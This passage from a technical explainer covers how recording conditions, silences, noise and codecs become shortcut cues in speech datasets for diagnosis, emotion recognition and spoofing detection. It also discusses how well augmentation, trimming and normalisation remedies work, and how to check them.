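The recording setup doesn't predict the diagnosis if everyone is recorded in one room with one microphone, or if five clinics each record patients and healthy people in the same proportion. Using five clinics is usually better, because a classifier trained in one room may fail in others.

The order of the sessions matters too. Suppose a team records all its patients in spring and all its healthy volunteers in autumn, in the same room with the same equipment. If someone changes the microphone gain in summer, the gain predicts the diagnosis. Alternating patients and volunteers within each day prevents this, but volunteers are harder to schedule because, unlike patients, they don't already come to the clinic. Partners who accompany patients to their appointments could serve as healthy speakers, provided the team recruits about as many male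 patients as female ones.

Jouaiti and Ma trace unintended cues in clinical data to unstandardised recording conditions, including microphones, rooms and preprocessing. If the team logs the device, site, date, gain and software for each recording, others can at least count how many recordings with each label came from each device. The team should also keep the original files, since conversion can hide where a difference came from. Recording half a minute of the empty room in each session makes it easier to check the background noise later, and recording a test sound played through a loudspeaker does the same for the room and microphone response.

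A written protocol doesn't guarantee that recordings are free of cues. The Neurovoz protocol specifies the same environment and equipment for everyone, yet classifiers could predict Parkinson's disease from the non-speech segments of the recordings somewhat better than chance.

### What the ASVspoof 5 organisers changed

Earlier ASVspoof editions took their genuine speech from about 100 speakers in an echo-free chamber. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which draws on audiobook readings by more than 4,000 people, recorded on many different devices. In the evaluation data, the organisers applied the same set of codecs to genuine and fake speech and saved everything in one file format.

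They also looked for properties that separated the classes without being evidence of synthesis. They found five candidates: the peak level, the lengths of the opening and closing silences, the total length and the energy. One synthesis system, for instance, always scaled its output to the maximum peak level. The organisers processed the evaluation recordings in three steps:

1. Scale the waveform so that its peak is 1.
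2. Cut the silence at each end at a random point.
3. Draw a random length between 4 and 10 seconds and keep an excerpt of that length.

Afterwards, genuine and fake speech had nearly the same distribution for each of the five properties, including energy, which the organisers had not adjusted directly. This is good evidence that none of the five remains a strong cue by itself, but a classifier could still use a combination of them or a property that nobody measured.

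The organisers left the training data unprocessed because they wanted participants to develop detectors that ignore such cues. Adding this data to ASVspoof 2019 therefore adds more recordings with a similar bias. Rubio and colleagues found that non-speech and some measures of energy separated genuine from fake speech more strongly in the combined training data than in the 2019 data alone. Error rates on the evaluation sets fell, but the detector trained with only RawBoost still relied on silence.

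The added data may also have introduced a new cue, since the detector trained with it apparently learned to treat noisy genuine speech as fake. When Rubio and colleagues added noise 5 dB below the speech to the fakes only, this detector's detection cost rose from 0.006 to about 0.015. When they added the noise to the genuine recordings as well, the detection cost rose to 0.30. The detector trained on the 2019 data alone had a detection cost of about 0.02 in both cases.

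Users can process the training data themselves before training, as Dao and colleagues did by trimming its silences. But the trimming threshold matters. Elabid and Arar trimmed ASVspoof 2019 and could still predict the label from the silences that remained.

Dataset creators who combine existing corpora can also choose ones whose recording conditions overlap. *SEAM*, which detects scripted speech, takes some of its spontaneous speech from podcasts with clean sound and some of its scripted speech from encyclopedia readings recorded with varied microphones and rooms. This weakens the link between sound quality and label but doesn't eliminate it.

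### Hiding one noise under another

Most remedies come later, when researchers alter the recordings during training. The simplest is to add noise. Take two corpora with equally loud speech, 60 dB above the background noise in one and 40 dB above it in the other. Their noise levels differ by 20 dB. Now add noise 15 dB below the speech to every recording. If the speech has a power of 1, the total noise power is

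- 10^(−1.5) + 10^(−6) = 0.03162 in the cleaner corpus,
- 10^(−1.5) + 10^(−4) = 0.03172 in the noisier one.

The difference is now about 0.01 dB, which is far too small to be a useful cue.

However, the added noise has to cover the original at every frequency. Suppose the noise in the second corpus is a hum at a single frequency, with a power of 0.0001. Added white noise spreads its power evenly over the 8,000 Hz that a file sampled at 16 kHz can contain, so its power in a 10 Hz band around the hum is only 0.00004. The hum is still 4 dB stronger than the added noise in that band. Noise recorded in the same rooms would cover it better.

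The noise also has to be in every recording, including those in the test. Augmentation usually doesn't add noise to every recording. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a spoofing detector on recordings that are each altered with a probability of one half, using one or two of eight kinds of alteration chosen at random. Only two of the eight add background noise, so if all kinds are equally likely, at least three quarters of the recordings get none. This kind of augmentation prepares a detector for noisy speech, but in the recordings without added noise, the original noise level predicts the label as well as before, and a network can still learn to use it.

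Adding the same noise to every recording does not remove the microphone's effect on the speech. If one microphone weakens speech around 1 kHz by 6 dB, the speech is still 6 dB weaker there after the noise is added, and a classifier can detect this wherever the speech is louder than the noise.

### Giving every class the same noise

Amiri and colleagues tried to break the link between noise and label in the emotion dataset with four background noises by adding the noises of the other three emotions to every training recording. Before adding a noise from recording b to recording a, they multiply it by √(P_a / P_b), where P_a and P_b are the powers of the speech in each recording. This makes the ratio of speech power to added noise power in a the same as it was in b.

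They tested this with the exact noise, which they knew because they had added it, and with an estimate from the pauses, which is all researchers normally have. They also tried adding only one noise, from another emotion chosen at random in each round of training. The table gives the average recall over the four emotions, in percent. The noisy test pairs noise and emotion in the same way as the original training data.

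| Training | Noise at −20 dB, noisy test | Noise at −20 dB, clean test | Noise at −10 dB, noisy test | Noise at −10 dB, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82.5 | 44.2 | 94.4 | 28.2 |
| All other noises, exact | 53.3 | 52.3 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| All other noises, estimated | 48.0 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| One random noise, exact | 74.3 | 47.9 | 86.8 | 37.1 |
| One random noise, estimated | 71.8 | 48.1 | 89.2 | 28.0 |

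With the exact noises, the two test scores are almost equal, so the classifier no longer benefits from the pairing. With estimated noises, the scores are still almost equal at −20 dB but differ by 12 points at −10 dB.

Adding one random noise hardly helps. Amiri and colleagues suggest that the network learns to ignore the added noise, which keeps changing, and to use the original one, which stays the same. Another, simpler reason is that a recording with kitchen and park noise must come from one of the two emotions originally paired with those noises. Noise alone therefore allows 50% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

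The remedy that works adds more noise to the speech and lowers the classifier's score on clean speech. A single noise is 10 dB below the speech, but four equally strong noises together are only 4 dB below it. Even with the exact noises, the classifier scores 45.8% to 52.3% on clean speech, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained on clean speech.

*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) applies the same idea to neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network. Many synthesis systems contain such a codec, so its traces may occur only in the fakes. Adding genuine speech that had passed through one codec to the training data typically lowered the detectors' error rate on speech resynthesised by other codecs by at least five percentage points. The paper suggests that the detectors had stopped treating codec traces in general as a sign of a fake.

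With a codec called Mimi, however, both detectors got worse at recognising fakes from CSM, the synthesis system paired with it. Mimi's traces are good evidence of a fake if hardly anyone sends genuine speech through the codec, but not once phones or messaging services adopt it. Whether a detector should ignore these traces depends on where people will use the detector.

### Simulated rooms, filters and codecs

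Adding noise to the training data doesn't prepare a detector for reverberation. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) altered the test recordings of LibriSeVoc, a corpus of genuine and resynthesised speech. One detector's equal error rate rose from 1.86% to 9.13% with added noise and to 21.39% with reverberation. This is a good reason to include simulated room reverberation in training, but it doesn't show that the detector had learned a shortcut.

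Researchers simulate a room by convolving the recording with another room's impulse response. The original echo remains, but a long simulated echo can cover the end of a shorter real one. The long echo also blurs the speech.

Random filtering is meant to hide differences between microphones. Suppose the patients' microphone makes one frequency band 6 dB weaker, and the recordings otherwise don't differ in that band. A classifier could then identify the diagnosis from the band's level every time. If the researcher changes that level at random, with a standard deviation of 6 dB, the best guess from the band is still right 69% of the time. With a standard deviation of 12 dB, it is right 60% of the time, but filtering this strong would probably damage the speech cues as well.

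A codec or low-pass filter can completely remove a cue that lies in the frequencies it discards, but differences at other frequencies may survive.

### How much augmentation helps

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of training the same detector on the same data. The table gives equal error rates (%) on all 14 of their test sets combined and on four of them individually.

| Training | Pooled | ASVspoof 5 | ADD 2022, track 1 | In-the-Wild | SONAR |
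|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.44 | 13.63 | 14.04 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| RawBoost only | 5.90 | 17.81 | 13.79 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| All eight kinds | 1.45 | 1.41 | 7.03 | 1.32 | 0.25 |

The full set of alterations reduced the pooled error rate by almost three quarters, while RawBoost alone slightly increased it. With the full set, the average error rate over the test sets fell from 3.29% to 1.24%, and two thirds of that drop came from ASVspoof 5 and ADD 2022. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation data includes speech processed with codecs such as MP3, Opus, Speex and Encodec, which were also used to alter the training data. The detector probably improved on ASVspoof 5 because it had been trained on coded speech.

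The training data includes the training parts of several test sets, so these aren't all tests on new corpora. In-the-Wild and SONAR contributed no training data, and the error rate rose slightly on one and fell on the other. Lin and colleagues report no test of whether the detector still relies on cues such as silence.

The gains in emotion recognition are smaller. *Domain mismatch and data augmentation in speech emotion recognition* used seven kinds of augmentation to make the corpora IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast more alike in sound quality and reverberation. Without augmentation, a network that had not been trained on CREMA-D had a weighted F1 on that corpus 36% lower than a network that had. Augmentation reduced this loss to 28%. It made results worse on IEMOCAP when that corpus was left out of training.

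The paper then swapped labels in IEMOCAP, so that angry speech was labelled happy, and sad speech neutral, and trained one network on this version and the correctly labelled MSP-Podcast together. Performance hardly changed. A network can learn conflicting labels for the same emotion only if it can tell the corpora apart, so augmentation had not made them indistinguishable. The remaining difference need not be acoustic, since IEMOCAP contains acted dialogues and MSP-Podcast contains podcasts.

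For language identification, Dey and colleagues found that adding altered recordings to the training data improved results on new corpora. Also training the network to recognize or ignore the type of alteration improved them further. But for infant cries, mixing in noise from the target hospital did not detectably improve results at that hospital.

### What the remedies can damage

**Trimming** silence can delete symptoms. People with Alzheimer's disease may pause more often, and removing all silence removes those pauses. Trimming only the ends of a recording keeps the pauses between phrases but still removes the delay before someone answers. Removing long pauses could also hurt *SEAM*, since hesitation is a plausible sign of spontaneous speech. If the voice activity detector misses quiet or slurred speech, trimming cuts more speech from patients than from healthy people.

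**Level normalisation** can turn a symptom into a noise cue. Suppose someone with Parkinson's disease speaks 10 dB more quietly than a healthy volunteer in the same room, with the same microphone gain. The background noise in the pauses is equally loud in both recordings. Scaling both to the same speech level makes the noise in the patient's recording 10 dB louder than in the volunteer's. A classifier can then predict the diagnosis from the pauses, which held no information about it before. If the gain and the distance to the microphone were constant, it may be better not to normalise the level.

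Subtracting each recording's average log spectrum has a similar drawback. It removes the microphone's filter, but also whatever is constant in the speaker's voice, which may include an effect of the disease.

Denoising can leave traces that depend on the original noise. In Amiri and colleagues' experiment with noise 20 dB below the speech, classifiers trained on denoised recordings scored 27.7% and 35.6% on clean speech, depending on the denoising model, compared with 44.2% for training on the untreated recordings. The scores may be lower partly because the clean test recordings had not gone through the denoiser.

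Any processing applied more often to one class can become a shortcut. This happens easily when a team has few patients and adds noisy copies of their recordings to balance the classes, because noise then indicates illness. Shim and colleagues' planted noise shows how strongly a detector can rely on such a cue. Padding can also become a shortcut, though less obviously. *SEAM* takes each training excerpt from a single source recording and fills any remaining time with room tone, breathing and similar sounds from a 14-hour collection. Its spontaneous recordings are often shorter than its scripted ones, so they may need more padding. Unless the designers pad scripted speech equally often, the padding could reveal the label.

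### Checking that a remedy worked

The detection tests have to be repeated on the processed recordings with newly trained classifiers. A non-speech classifier trained on the original recordings may fail after denoising because the recordings no longer resemble its training data, while one trained on the denoised recordings could learn the traces that denoising left. Jouaiti and Ma's three conditions (the first second, the non-speech segments and the full recording) are easy to rerun. Training a classifier to identify the corpus within each label can check for differences between corpora that affect the speech itself.

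These tests show what remains in the data. Researchers can test whether the detector still uses it by changing the cue in the test recordings, as in the experiments with added silence. Spoofing researchers can also compare results on the standard ASVspoof 2021 subsets with results on the hidden subsets, which have no non-speech segments. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses the hidden subsets for this purpose. If a remedy reduces a detector's reliance on silence, the detector's results on the standard and hidden subsets should become more similar.

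A remedy that destroys the speech cues can also make results more similar, so similarity alone doesn't show that a remedy works. With noise 20 dB below the speech, estimated noises closed the gap between Amiri and colleagues' two tests. But they raised the score on clean speech only from 44.2% to 47.8%, about a quarter of the way to the 59.3% of a classifier trained on clean speech.

In practice, a new corpus has to replace the clean test. It should be collected under a different protocol, and the non-speech test should show no sign of the same cue in it. A successful remedy may well lower the score on the original corpus, since the classifier can no longer use the shortcut there. If the score on the new corpus doesn't rise, the remedy may have removed useful speech cues too, or the classifier may never have relied on the cue.
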